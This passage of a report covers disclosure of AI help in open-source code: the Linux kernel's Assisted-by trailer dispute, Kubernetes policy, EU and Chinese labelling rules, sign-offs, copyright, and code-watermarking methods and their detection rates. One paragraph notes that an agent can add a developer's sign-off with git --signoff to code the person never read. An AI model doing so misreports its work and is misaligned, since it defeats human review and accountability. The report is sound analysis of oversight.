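| `Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse` | Use of some model, and the code checkers (Brauner) |
| `Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases` | The task the model did (Pinchart) |
| `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]` | Several tasks, in short standard terms (Ryabitsev) |

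Brauner also suggested abandoning the kernel-wide rule and letting each subsystem, such as networking or memory management, set its own. Reviewers who wanted detailed disclosure could then ask for it without imposing it on everyone else.

On 22 July Corbet (2026) circulated Brauner's shorter version for wider comment, unsure whether there was enough agreement to apply it. At least one maintainer had been stripping the trailers from patches before applying them, and Corbet asked whether the change would stop this. The 5% figure may therefore leave out some contributors who followed the rule, because Corbet could count only the trailers that reached the Git history.

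The documentation changes for Linux 7.3 included the shorter version. It removed the advertising, but also the model's name, which both of Corbet's reasons depended on. A later search for "LLM" could find commits made with AI help, but not those that involved a particular model.

### October 2026: the requirement goes

By the 2026 Maintainers Summit, held in Prague on 8 October, LWN had counted 18,533 non-merge changes in Linux 7.3 up to the seventh test release. According to Linux Stans, 1,884 of these, or about 10%, had an Assisted-by trailer. That share was roughly double the one in the early count for 7.2.

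Most people at the meeting still thought the trailer had failed. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now used language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others ignored it for fear of a backlash. Few maintainers asked submitters about AI. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit using the tools and worried that a compulsory trailer might deter them altogether. Shuah Khan still found the trailer useful.

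Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel should have a "Not-assisted-by" trailer instead. Arnd Bergmann replied that this would help decide which contributors to spend time on.

LWN's report on the meeting, as quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), says that "maintainers still want to know about how a patch was created". The participants agreed that this information, including any use of AI, did not need to go into the changelog (the permanent commit message), and suggested putting it in the cover letter. Ryabitsev had proposed almost the same arrangement 15 months earlier.

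The next day, Levin posted a patch to remove the requirement. A revised version also removed checkpatch's support for the trailer, and Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the rule in July, backed its removal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

According to OpenNET's summary, Pinchart objected that the community should still state formally what it expects and will accept, even though some people will always cheat. Torvalds answered on 13 October by sarcastically suggesting that Pinchart also give up compilers and text editors. Torvalds wrote "We're not going to make stupid rules" about forbidding tools for particular jobs, and expected developers to understand their code whatever tools they used.

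This argument was stronger against a ban than against a disclosure rule, because contributors can disclose a tool and keep using it. The comparison with compilers still has some force, because nobody asks contributors to disclose compilers, and the old rule specifically told them not to. Defenders of the disclosure rule needed to explain why a language model was different.

Levin's patch was still unmerged on 16 October, but by early November the Linux kernel documentation on AI assistants no longer had an attribution section or mentioned Assisted-by. It still barred agents from signing off on patches and held the human submitter fully responsible. It also gave AI tools a procedure for fixing bugs, which required them to state plainly if they could not test a fix or reproduce the bug.

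Contributors no longer need to record AI help in the commit, but they should still tell reviewers about it when it is substantial. Levin's proposal did not change the kernel's separate document on generated content, which asks contributors to disclose their use of code-generation tools, as Pinchart (2026) had pointed out in July. Some headlines went further than the decision, including Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), which is correct about the trailer but not about disclosure to reviewers.

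Torvalds soon showed what a free-form account can include. After posting patches in October for a slowdown that occurs when many processors read the same file, Torvalds described directing the work and running the benchmarks, while Claude Code wrote the implementation, tests and first documentation. Reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations. With only an "Assisted-by: LLM" line, they would have known much less about which parts a person had checked.

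### What disclosure is good for

A permanent record is most useful when people discover a problem after the merge. Suppose researchers find that one model often leaves out a certain memory check. If contributors have named the model in their commits, maintainers can list those commits and inspect them first. LPAR argues that without such records, nobody will easily tell whether language models introduced a serious defect.

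Low compliance weakens this argument more for copyright than for flaws. If a court ruled that a model's output infringed someone's copyright, the project could not declare itself free of infringing code based on a list that omitted most of the affected commits. Even a partial list would help with a recurring flaw, because maintainers could study the flaw in the marked commits, write a program to detect it, and run that program on the entire kernel.

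Disclosure can also help reviewers before the merge. A maintainer in the thread on removing the requirement used disclosure to decide how to review a patch and how much priority to give it. This maintainer needed the information in readable form at submission, but did not need a trailer. Another participant, quoted by Hildenbrand (2026), valued the trailer because it let reviewers start a conversation with people who admitted using AI, and point to the rules when others misbehaved.

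David Hildenbrand found the trailer less useful because it did not show how a contributor had used a model, and a contributor might have used a model even if the patch had no trailer. Pinchart's and Ryabitsev's versions would have shown how the model was used, but would not have solved the problem of missing trailers.

Mauro Carvalho Chehab disagreed that reviewers needed disclosure at all. He cared only whether a patch passed review. He thought careless AI patches were easy to recognise from their ornate descriptions, useless comments and needless rewrites. He suggested that Sashiko, the kernel's AI review bot, could flag them more reliably than contributors would. He still wanted an explicit ban on non-trivial patches that nobody had reviewed and modified.

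Carvalho Chehab's signs would identify the worst patches, but a skilled contributor using a good model would leave few such signs. The signs also can't prove that a contributor used AI. A participant in the thread on simplifying the trailer considered enforcement impossible because a suspect can deny using AI, and believed this had already happened in the memory-management subsystem.

The case for a permanent trailer therefore depends mainly on later searches, which need the model's name and high compliance. The kernel dropped the model's name in the summer and never had high compliance. A mandatory trailer makes more sense for a company whose developers all use the same configured tools, because it could have both.

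### Kubernetes requires disclosure but forbids the trailer

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many computers, requires contributors to disclose their use of AI tools but forbids them to list an AI as a commit's co-author or credit it in commit trailers such as "assisted-by" or "co-developed", according to an LWN summary quoted by Pinchart (2026). The policy is in the project's pull request guide.

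This serves the reviewers who wanted to know how to read a patch, and it avoids free advertising and the suggestion that a model is an author. Pinchart, who saw little value in the kernel's trailer, recommended a similar approach for kernel patches. Contributors could put the information in the cover letter, or below the line of three dashes in an emailed patch, where Git discards it when a maintainer applies the patch.

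The disadvantage falls on people outside the project. Someone building a training corpus from a copy of the repository would find no sign of AI use in the commits, even if every contributor had disclosed it. They would also have to collect the pull requests and match each one to its commits. For the kernel, they would have to search the mailing-list archives for cover letters, which may describe AI use in any words the contributor likes. A supporter of the trailer argued in the July thread that a standard tag is easier to see and search for than "vague paragraphs".

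A project can reduce this loss by adding a fixed field to its pull-request form, with choices such as "none", "tests or documentation", "part of the code" and "most of the code". Reviewers would still get a quick answer, and outsiders could download the answers in bulk. The project should also check its merge settings, because a squash merge may copy the pull request's description, including the disclosure, into the permanent history.

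Kubernetes requires contributors to disclose AI use but forbids co-author trailers for AI tools, which Claude Code adds by default. A contributor who follows the disclosure rule could therefore break the trailer rule by accident. Projects with a similar policy need an automatic check that rejects the forbidden trailers and explains how to remove them.

### Telling whether a rule works

A count of disclosures does not show what share of people complied, because the number who should have disclosed is unknown. Airlie's guess of 90% doesn't solve this problem for the kernel, because it refers to contributors, whereas LWN counted changes. Someone who often uses a model may still write many patches without one.

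Suppose all 1,884 trailers in the Linux 7.3 count were truthful. If models helped with 20% of the 18,533 changes, about half of the assisted changes had the trailer, and 11% of the unmarked changes were also assisted. If models helped with 50%, only a fifth of the assisted changes had the trailer, and 44% of the unmarked changes were assisted, so a reviewer could learn almost nothing from a missing trailer.

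A project can narrow the range by choosing merged changes at random, asking the contributors privately how they made them, and promising not to reject or revert the work because of the answer. Some will still lie, but fewer will have a reason to. Maintainers should also check whether anyone removes disclosures before merging, and whether reviewers treat disclosed changes differently. If reviewers treat them the same, the information serves no purpose during review, however many people supply it.

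Gleixner's joke also suggests requiring every contributor to answer yes or no about using AI. Under the kernel's rule, a missing trailer could mean that the contributor used no AI, didn't know the rule, forgot it or chose to hide something. If an answer were required, a blank would show only that someone skipped the question. The requirement would rule out ignorance and forgetfulness, and contributors who wanted to hide their AI use would have to make an explicit false statement.

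The kernel's experience is good evidence that a project can't make disclosure work just by adding a paragraph to its documentation. It is weaker evidence against mandatory disclosure in general, because the kernel's main guide omitted the rule at first, its checking script flagged the trailer, at least one maintainer deleted the trailer, and few maintainers asked about AI. The share of marked changes still doubled between the two counts, although this may reflect greater use of AI as much as better compliance.

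### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to providers, mainly the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own names. If a system generates synthetic "audio, image, video or text content", its provider must ensure that the output has a machine-readable mark and is detectable as artificial. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the type of content.

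The duty under this paragraph therefore falls on the company that offers a coding agent, not on a developer who submits the agent's patch or a maintainer who merges it. A project can drop its own disclosure rule without affecting the company's obligations.

The Act does not define "text", and Article 50(2) does not mention code, so it is unclear whether the marking duty covers source code. On a literal reading, source code is text, since a language model produces it token by token as it does prose, often in the same answer. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, suggest a narrower reading. They justify marking by citing the risks of misinformation, manipulation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception, and an unmarked sorting function poses little risk of any of these. A cautious provider would assume that the duty covers code, because the literal reading is at least as natural as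 the narrower one.

The Act exempts systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. An assistant that reindents a file or corrects spelling in comments would probably qualify, but an agent that writes a new function from a bug report would not. The empty-list fix changes only eight lines, but it is closer to the new function because it is meant to change how the program behaves.

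Autocompletion is harder to classify because it leaves the developer's half-typed line unchanged but may add most of the function after it. A coding agent may also format existing code and write new code in the same session. The words "to the extent" suggest that the exception could cover the formatting but not the new code, in which case a provider would need either to separate the two or to mark everything.

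The duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed on amendments that gave providers of systems already on the market by 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply.

The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 and its voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling are meant to help providers apply the law. The first draft of the code, from December 2025, called for several layers of marking, including metadata and watermarks, because no single technique was good enough. This is hard to do for software code because an ordinary source file has no standard place for metadata and a short function has little room for a watermark. Neither document can change the Act, and the courts ultimately decide what "text" means.

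### China's labelling measures

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They cover text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and "other information", a broader list than the EU's. They do not mention source code, so its treatment is uncertain in China too, although the phrase "other information" makes it harder to argue that code is exempt.

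The measures distinguish labels that people can see or hear from labels stored in a file's data. Certain services, including those that imitate human writing or conversation, must add a visible label. Providers must also add a label to the file's metadata with details such as the provider's name or code and a number for the content. A user can ask for output without the visible label, but the provider must first set out the user's responsibilities in an agreement and must keep records for at least six months.

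The Chinese measures also apply to users and platforms. People who publish generated content through online platforms must declare it, and platforms must check for labels and warn their users about content that appears to be generated. No one may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label. Article 50(2) imposes no comparable duties on users or platforms.

If the measures cover code, a developer who uploads a function written by an AI agent to a public hosting site in China might have to declare it. The site would then have to look for labels in source files, which usually have no metadata to hold them. A comment at the top of each file could serve as a visible label, but the next developer could delete it during an ordinary clean-up. It is unclear under the measures whether that deletion would count as malicious.

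## Assigning responsibility for a machine-written change

The EU and Chinese marking duties may help people identify code that a model wrote, but a project still needs a person to take responsibility for it. Many open-source projects rely on the sign-off, a line that a contributor adds to a commit message to accept a short legal statement. That statement dates from a time when contributors submitted patches that they or other people had typed.

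### What a sign-off certifies

The statement is the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin*, first published in 2004. A contributor who signs off certifies at least one of the first three points below, and also agrees to the fourth:

- (a) The contributor created the change, in whole or in part, and has the right to submit it under the file's open-source licence.
- (b) The change builds on earlier work that, as far as the contributor knows, has a suitable open-source licence, and the contributor has the right to submit the modified version.
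- (c) Another person certified (a), (b) or (c) and handed over the change, and the contributor has not modified it.
- (d) The change and the sign-off are public, and the project may keep and redistribute the record indefinitely.

A patch can collect several sign-offs as it passes from its author through one or more maintainers. Each sign-off certifies the four points of the Developer Certificate of Origin, none of which concerns testing, quality or whether the signer understands the code.

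A patch that a model wrote from a single prompt is hard to fit to these points. Point (c) fails because a model is not a person and can't certify anything. In the comments on Corbet's *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (2025), one reader argued that (a) and (b) fail too, since the submitter did not write the patch and can't know what earlier work it draws on. Replying to a similar objection, the kernel developer Laurent Pinchart said that people still disputed whether (a) or (b) covered such patches, but that a signer need not be the author. The kernel project accepts machine-written patches with a human sign-off, so in practice it interprets the certificate broadly.

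The Linux kernel project does not accept a sign-off from an AI agent. According to its documentation, only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The certificate is useful because other people can hold the signer to it, for example by refusing later patches or by suing. Nobody could be held to an agent's sign-off, even though it would look the same in the log.

The ban also requires a person to step in. The documentation tells agents to commit a fix without a sign-off and never to send anything themselves. This safeguard is easy to defeat because Git's `--signoff` option takes the name from the developer's settings. An agent working on Dana Reed's computer can add Reed's sign-off to code that Reed has never read. A team that relies on sign-offs should therefore block its agents from using that option.

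### Four questions that one name used to answer

Before coding agents, readers could usually assume that the person who signed a patch had written it, understood it, had the right to submit it and would help repair it. When an agent writes the patch, each of these may be true of a different party.

| Question | Best evidence | What a provenance mark adds |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the change? | Trailer, line record or session record | A direct answer, if the mark is truthful and survives the merge |
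| Who understood it? | The submitter's answers to reviewers | A reason to ask, but no answer |
| Who had the right to submit it? | Sign-off, employer's permission, the tool's terms | A list of commits to check if a court rules against a model |
| Who will repair it? | A named maintainer for that part of the project | Nothing |

Some kernel developers wanted the sign-off to also cover understanding. Steven Rostedt suggested documenting that a signer understands the code and can fix problems with it, and Al Viro wanted somebody who could handle "active questioning" about every patch, as Corbet reported in August 2025. Questioning is a better test of understanding than a signature, but a contributor can pass the questions to the agent and paste back its replies.

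Those replies will usually be right, which makes the wrong ones hard to notice. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, checked what Claude told its user as it wrote all 21,000 lines of a program. Claude's explanations of existing mechanisms were 91.1% accurate and its diagnoses of root causes 89.3%, but its proposed design fixes were only 79.4% accurate. These figures come from one project and may differ for other agents and kinds of software.

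When submitters sign off on their right to submit generated code, they take responsibility for a copyright risk they can't fully check. The kernel developer Michal Hocko asked how maintainers could know that such code contained nobody else's copyrighted work, and Sasha Levin answered that the submitter's sign-off was meant to cover that. As Corbet noted, submitters are probably no better able to judge this than maintainers are. They can read the tool's terms and ask their employer, but they can't compare each function with everything the model trained on.

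Repairing a change depends on someone staying to maintain it. Corbet described a newcomer who sent a large set of machine-generated patches to fill gaps in the kernel's memory-management documentation. Reviewers asked sharp questions and got no reply. Someone who had spent weeks writing those pages by hand would probably have defended them, and maintainers could once take that effort as a sign that the contributor would stay. Now, before merging a large change, a project has to ask who will maintain it.

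A coding agent may well write the fix for a security vulnerability, but a person still has to decide that the fix is right and release it. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined commits cited in GitHub's reviewed security advisories, which are public notices of vulnerabilities. In 448 advisories, at least one cited commit directly credited a coding agent.

### The undisclosed patch in Linux 6.15

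In June 2025 Levin told a conference that a language model had written one of Levin's patches in Linux 6.15, including its commit message. Levin had reviewed and tested the patch but had not told Rostedt, the maintainer who accepted it, that a model wrote it.

The patch changed a table in the kernel's tracing code, which records events for debugging, to use standard hash table functions. The model correctly converted the table's size from 128 entries to the exponent 7, because the new functions expect a power of two. It also dropped the marker `__read_mostly`, which tells the compiler to store the table with other data that rarely changes, and the commit message did not mention the removal. A variant of the new function would have kept the marker.

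A reader found the omission soon after Corbet's report on the talk appeared. The mistake was small because the marker only affects speed, and another reader thought that removing it might even help. Levin, who had written the kernel's hash-table functions, had missed it too.

Rostedt learned from the article that a model had written the patch. He had suspected some kind of tool and considered asking, but let the removal pass because he believed Levin would not have dropped the marker without saying so. If he had known, he wrote, "I would not have trusted the patch as much as I did". Levin replied that developers had sent patches made with other tools for over a decade without a special tag. Rostedt answered that those patches normally name the tool in the commit message, and that he also includes the script he gave it so others can check it.

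Nobody can test Rostedt's belief, formed in hindsight, that he would have caught the mistake. His account of why he missed it is more useful. He relied on Levin's knowledge of the code instead of reading the change more closely, and he took Levin's name as a sign that every deletion was deliberate. Rostedt could be misled about that even if Levin's sign-off was valid.

### Tracing a vulnerability to a year-old commit

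Suppose a web application unpacks archives that users upload. A researcher finds that the application doesn't check the file names inside them, so an attacker can use a name containing "../" to write outside the intended folder. The project merged this code a year ago and has merged 6,000 commits since.

An investigator first fixes the fault, then runs `git blame` on the version before the fix to find the commit that introduced it. Here the fault is a missing check, so the fix only adds lines, and the investigator has to trace the surrounding lines because there is no faulty line to trace. `git blame` can also fail to find the original commit when someone moves part of a file. Leith's tracing tool searched older versions for the moved text but could not find the origin of 11.4% of code blocks until it also searched by function name.

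The investigator's options now depend on the record. Suppose 900 of the 6,000 commits are marked with the same model as the faulty commit, and 70 of those 900 handle file names.

| Record | What the investigator can recover | Further commits to check |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | The submitter, the reviewers, the dates and any surviving discussion | The submitter's other commits |
| Trailer naming the model | All of that, and the model's name and perhaps its version | The 900 commits that name the model, starting with the 70 that handle file names |
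| Session record | The developer's request, the files the agent read, the tests it ran and the errors it fixed | Other commits from that session, and from sessions with the same instructions |

Whichever of these records is available, the investigator should also search the whole project for code that unpacks archives. Because this fault is easy to describe, that search may find more than using the trailer would. The trailer is more useful for faults that are hard to search for, such as a tendency to omit permission checks.

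The session record can show why the check was missing. If the developer told the agent to keep every file name as it appeared in the archive, other developers' commits with the same model are no more suspect than before. If the agent left out the check without any such instruction, all 900 are worth reviewing. The record may also show earlier errors that never reached Git. Leith found that 15 of 105 code-generation events, or 14.3%, contained a mistake that the tests caught and Claude fixed before committing. Even in this unusually complete dataset, some transcripts were missing.

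None of these records proves that the model is worse than a person. The model helped with 15% of the project's commits, so if it also helped with 15% of the commits that introduced vulnerabilities, the commits it helped with introduced vulnerabilities at the same rate as the rest.

Researchers at Georgia Tech trace public vulnerabilities in much the same way for their Vibe Security Radar. They work back from the fix to the commit that introduced the fault, look there for signs of 40 AI tools, and use a language model to judge whether that commit really caused the vulnerability. By 20 March 2026 they had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, called this a lower bound. The OpenClaw project had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely machine-written,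 but the team could confirm only about 20 cases because most traces of AI had been stripped away.

The monthly count rose from six in January to 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Advisories of all kinds also rose sharply in 2026, so this increase does not show that machine-written code became more dangerous. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories from that year by late September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years.

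### Copyright and open-source licences

A contributor may have the right to submit code that nobody holds copyright in, but open-source licences depend on copyright. The GPL, the licence of the Linux kernel, lets anyone copy and modify the code, but requires those who distribute it to offer the source under the same terms. Breaking those terms infringes copyright only if the code is copyrighted.

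US copyright law requires a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that copyright does not protect wholly machine-generated work, and that prompts alone do not give a user enough control to count as its author (Copyright Alliance, *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*). A person's own work remains protected when they use AI as an aid. A person can also gain protection by creatively selecting or arranging generated material (DLA Piper, 2025).

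The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) covers works that combine human and machine-generated material. Applicants must disclose any machine-generated material that is more than trivial and claim only the human contribution.

LPAR argues that unmarked machine-written code will make the Linux kernel's licence unenforceable in the US, because nobody can claim copyright in the human-written parts if nobody can tell which parts those are. It argues that companies can then take Linux and make it proprietary.

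This goes too far, because the guidance applies to someone who registers a work and does not require a mark on each commit. A reader in an LWN (2025) discussion also objected that only the model's own original work lacks copyright. The kernel contains decades of human code, so a company that copied all of it would still infringe. Developers who substantially rewrite a model's draft can also claim copyright in what they added.

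The argument is stronger for new projects. For the program that Leith studied, the user gave 678 instructions, but no person wrote any of the code. Under the Copyright Office's view, those instructions alone would not make the user the code's author, so a copyleft licence on it might protect very little. Marks would help in a project that mixes human and machine-written code, because the owner generally has to register a US work before suing and say which parts people wrote, though marks would not create copyright in the machine-written parts. A court could still disagree with the Copyright Office, which left further guidance on particular uses of AI to the courts, according to NYU's *Human Input Necessary for Copyrightability of Works Created with Artificial Intelligence*.

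### When one person signs more than anyone could read

The kernel's rule makes the submitter responsible for reviewing all generated code. This is reasonable for a contributor who sends five patches a month, but agents let one person send hundreds.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. They found 42 accounts that had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter. The share of these accounts' pull requests that another person formally reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In projects that were active throughout, the share fell less, to about 40%. It stayed near 80% for other contributors' pull requests with no sign of AI use.

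Reviewers also left fewer comments per changed line. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest.

These figures don't show whether the submitters read their own code, because they cover only reviews by other people. Bodkin and colleagues also chose the 42 accounts by volume, and some may mostly submit routine updates. The number of pull requests is a better guide to what a submitter could have read. A quarter has about 65 working days, so someone who submits 300 pull requests in that time would have to read four or five a day, which is possible if they are small. Someone who submits 3,000 would have about ten minutes for each, even if they did nothing else.

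People stop reading carefully well before they run out of time. In another comment on Corbet's article, Willy Tarreau recalled going through about 6,000 kernel patches in a weekend and sometimes noticing that he had answered yes or no without thinking. Someone else had already done one round of selection on those patches.

A sign-off at this volume still identifies someone to blame, but it is poor evidence that anyone understood the change. It can also be unfair to the signer. Bodkin and colleagues discuss the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not understand or control. An employer that expects hundreds of merges a month and a sign-off on each puts its developers in that position. Automated review may catch more bugs, but it doesn't help the signer understand the code.

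Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain its design and behaviour at short notice, without help from AI. A failure would pause any release that depends on the work until someone could explain it, but would not count against anyone in performance reviews.

The auditors could check a random sample of the work instead of all of it. If nobody understands a share *f* of the work, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a quarter of the work is not understood, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% is not understood, the same chance would require 90 audits.

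The proposal is for leading AI companies, and none has tried it. A volunteer project could not hold 90-minute oral examinations, but it could ask a few questions about randomly chosen changes and limit how many unreviewed pull requests each contributor may have open. It would also need to name a maintainer for each large change before merging it, because a contributor who can explain the code today may have left the project by the time it breaks.

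## Watermarking code as it is generated

A watermark is part of the code, so unlike a trailer or a sign-off, it can survive when someone copies a file without its commit history. The company that runs the model has few ways to insert one, because the program must still work.

### The green-list method

Many watermarks for generated text build on a method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which often has 50,000 or more, then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The watermark changes the scores just before the draw:

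1. A program combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random-number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. The program adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities, which now favour green.

The split changes with the previous token, so a reader sees no pattern. Someone with the key can recreate every split from the text alone, without running the model, and count the green tokens. The detector then calculates

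z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens counted, G is the number of those that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Chance alone would make about γT of the tokens green. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much G typically differs from γT by chance. So z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest calling a text marked if z is above 4, which should happen by chance in about three of every 100,000 unmarked texts. In their test on news-style prose, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the detector found 98.4% of marked 200-token passages.

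The low false-positive rate depends on each token being a separate piece of evidence. In code, the same pair of tokens may occur dozens of times in a file, and the second token gets the same colour each time. A repetitive human-written file could therefore get a high score by accident. Counting each pair only once fixes this.

### Why code is hard to mark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues warned that some text is nearly impossible to mark, and gave this loop as an example:

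```
for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]
```

After the first few tokens, a person and a model would write almost the same code. Such text has low entropy, meaning that the model gives nearly all of its probability to one next token. A small δ can't change which token the model picks. A large δ can, but the new token may be wrong. In *Who Wrote this Code?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) show a case in which the model should have written `sum` after `return`, but `sum` was on the red list. The model wrote `mean`, which was green, and broke the program.

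Forced tokens also make the watermark harder to detect. Suppose a function has 200 tokens and γ = 0.5. Syntax and earlier choices force 140 of them, and 70 of those are green by chance. The model has a choice for the other 60, and the watermark makes 48 of them green.

| Tokens counted | T | G | Expected by chance | Surplus | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 118 | 100 | 18 | 7.07 | 2.5 |
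| Free ones only | 60 | 48 | 30 | 18 | 3.87 | 4.6 |

The surplus is 18 whether or not the forced tokens are counted, but counting them nearly doubles the standard deviation. A detector with a threshold of 4 therefore finds this function only if it counts just the free tokens. Unmarked code would reach the score for all tokens about once in 180 tries, and the score for free tokens alone about once in 600,000.

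Lee and colleagues built their method, SWEET, on this idea. While the model writes, SWEET calculates the entropy at each position and adds δ only if the entropy is above a threshold. The detector recalculates the entropy and counts only the tokens where it is above the same threshold.

They tested SWEET with the StarCoder model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests. Without a watermark, the model solved 33.4% of the problems at the first attempt. With an ordinary green-list watermark strong enough to be detected reliably, it solved 25.3%. With SWEET, it solved 32.6%, and the detector found 83.5% of the watermarked solutions while wrongly flagging fewer than 5% of human-written ones.

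The threshold needs tuning because forced tokens get in if it is too low, and too few tokens carry the mark if it is too high. The detector also has to run the original model, or a close relative, to recalculate the entropy. Ideally it would also use the original prompt, which someone who finds a file in a repository rarely has. Lee and colleagues tried general prompts instead, and detection got worse but was still better than with the ordinary green list.

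### Leaving the syntax alone

A high-entropy position is not always safe to mark. In *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, Kim, Park and Han (2025) measured the entropy of different kinds of token in Python and found that keywords had the highest average. At the start of a line, a model may give `if`, `for` and `return` similar probabilities, but the choice determines what the program does. On one benchmark, 12.6% of the tokens that SWEET selected for marking were part of the syntax.

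Kim and colleagues' method, STONE, first draws a provisional token. If this is a syntax token (a keyword, operator, delimiter, type name or space), STONE leaves the probabilities as they are. Otherwise it favours the green list and draws again. This doesn't fully protect syntax, because the second draw can still produce a syntax token. The detector ignores syntax tokens and needs only the key, the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a list of syntax elements. It checked a benchmark's solutions in 4.6 seconds, compared with 34.7 for SWEET.

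Code marked with STONE passed more tests than code marked with SWEET in Python, C++ and Java. Kim and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen marked sample scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. STONE reached 0.982 on MBPP+, a collection of simple Python tasks, but only 0.777 on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests.

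A detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss most marked code when false alarms must be rare. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) corrected three errors in STONE's software and retested it on HumanEval+ with a stronger mark. The AUROC was 0.869, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the detector found only 42.8% of the marked code.

If a watermark avoids syntax, much of the code left to mark is names, values and comments, which developers often change later. *MCGMark* (2024) instead leaves tokens unmarked after words such as `def` and `class`, inside brackets and quotation marks, and after an equals sign, because names and values often appear there. Its mark should survive more editing, but fewer tokens can carry it.

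All these methods have trouble detecting short changes. If 80% of the free tokens are green, as in the example, z is 0.6 times the square root of their number, so a detector needs about 45 free tokens to reach a score of 4. If 30% of tokens are free, that means about 150 tokens of code. The eight-line fix for the empty list might have 80 tokens, 24 of them free, and a score of about 2.9. A detector with a threshold of 4 would miss the fix even if nobody edited it.

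### Four other ways to place a mark

A company can mark code after a model has written it. Choi and colleagues do this by rewriting Python into equivalent forms. A comparison can be `a < b` or `b > a`, an empty list can be `[]` or `list()`, and a variable can be `num_val` or `NumVal`. Each choice stores one or two bits of a 24-bit identifier, enough to label about 16.8 million models. A secret key determines which bit each place in the file stores. In a longer file, several places store the same bit, so the detector can take a majority vote. An error-correcting code then repairs some of the bits the vote gets wrong.

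This needs no access to the model, so a toolmaker or an employer could mark any model's output before it reaches a repository. But the code must be long enough to hold the whole identifier. A seven-line function that Choi and colleagues use as an illustration has about four places for bits, which is far too few.

Rewriting code to watermark it can also change what the code does. In Python, changing `a + b` to `b + a` gives the same result for ordinary numbers but not for text. A project that enforces one style of variable name may also reject `NumVal` or change it back.

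In *SWaRL*, Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train the model itself to write recognisable code. For each attempt, 60% of the reward depends on passing tests and 40% on whether a detector identifies the code as the model's. They periodically retrain the detector on the model's newest output, so the two adapt to each other. The detector is similar to a classifier for a single model, except that training has made the model's style more distinctive. No formula gives the false-positive rate, so the provider has to measure it on human-written code. The provider also has to train the model, host it and keep the detector private.

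A company that rents someone else's model can't change its scores or its training, but it can change the prompt. In *PromptMark*, Fahad, Fuad and Sakib (2026) prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to choose names and comments that begin with certain letters. A secret key determines these letters from the 10 to 12 that most often start names in human-written Python. A program then runs the tests, counts the initials, and prompts the model again if a test fails or the mark is too weak. Most tasks need one or two attempts, at about 1.5 cents each with Claude.

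This method only works if whoever writes the prompt cooperates, and for a coding agent that is usually the toolmaker. The detector compares the share of names that start with a green letter to the share in ordinary code, which was between 52% and 62% in the benchmarks. A project with unusual naming habits would need its own baseline, or the detector might flag files that people wrote.

Green lists normally show only whether a mark is present. *SYNMARK* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) uses a related method to embed an eight-bit message, enough for 256 labels, as the model writes. Each token helps carry two of the bits. In earlier methods the neighbouring tokens determined which two, so renaming a variable could make the detector count a token towards the wrong bits. *SYNMARK* instead chooses the two bits with a small neural network that processes all the code so far and learns to make the same choice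 for equivalent versions. It also limits δ where the mark would otherwise displace a keyword or operator to which the model gives a clearly higher probability. The provider has to build this into its service, and the detector needs the same trained network.

Fahad and colleagues suggest that a provider could avoid embedding messages by giving each model its own key and testing a file against every key. But each added key raises the chance of a false alarm. With 100 keys, each with a 1% false-positive rate, a human-written file has a 63% chance of matching at least one if the tests are independent.

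### Detection rates and working code

| Method | Marked code detected | False-positive rate | Problems solved with the mark, and without it | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
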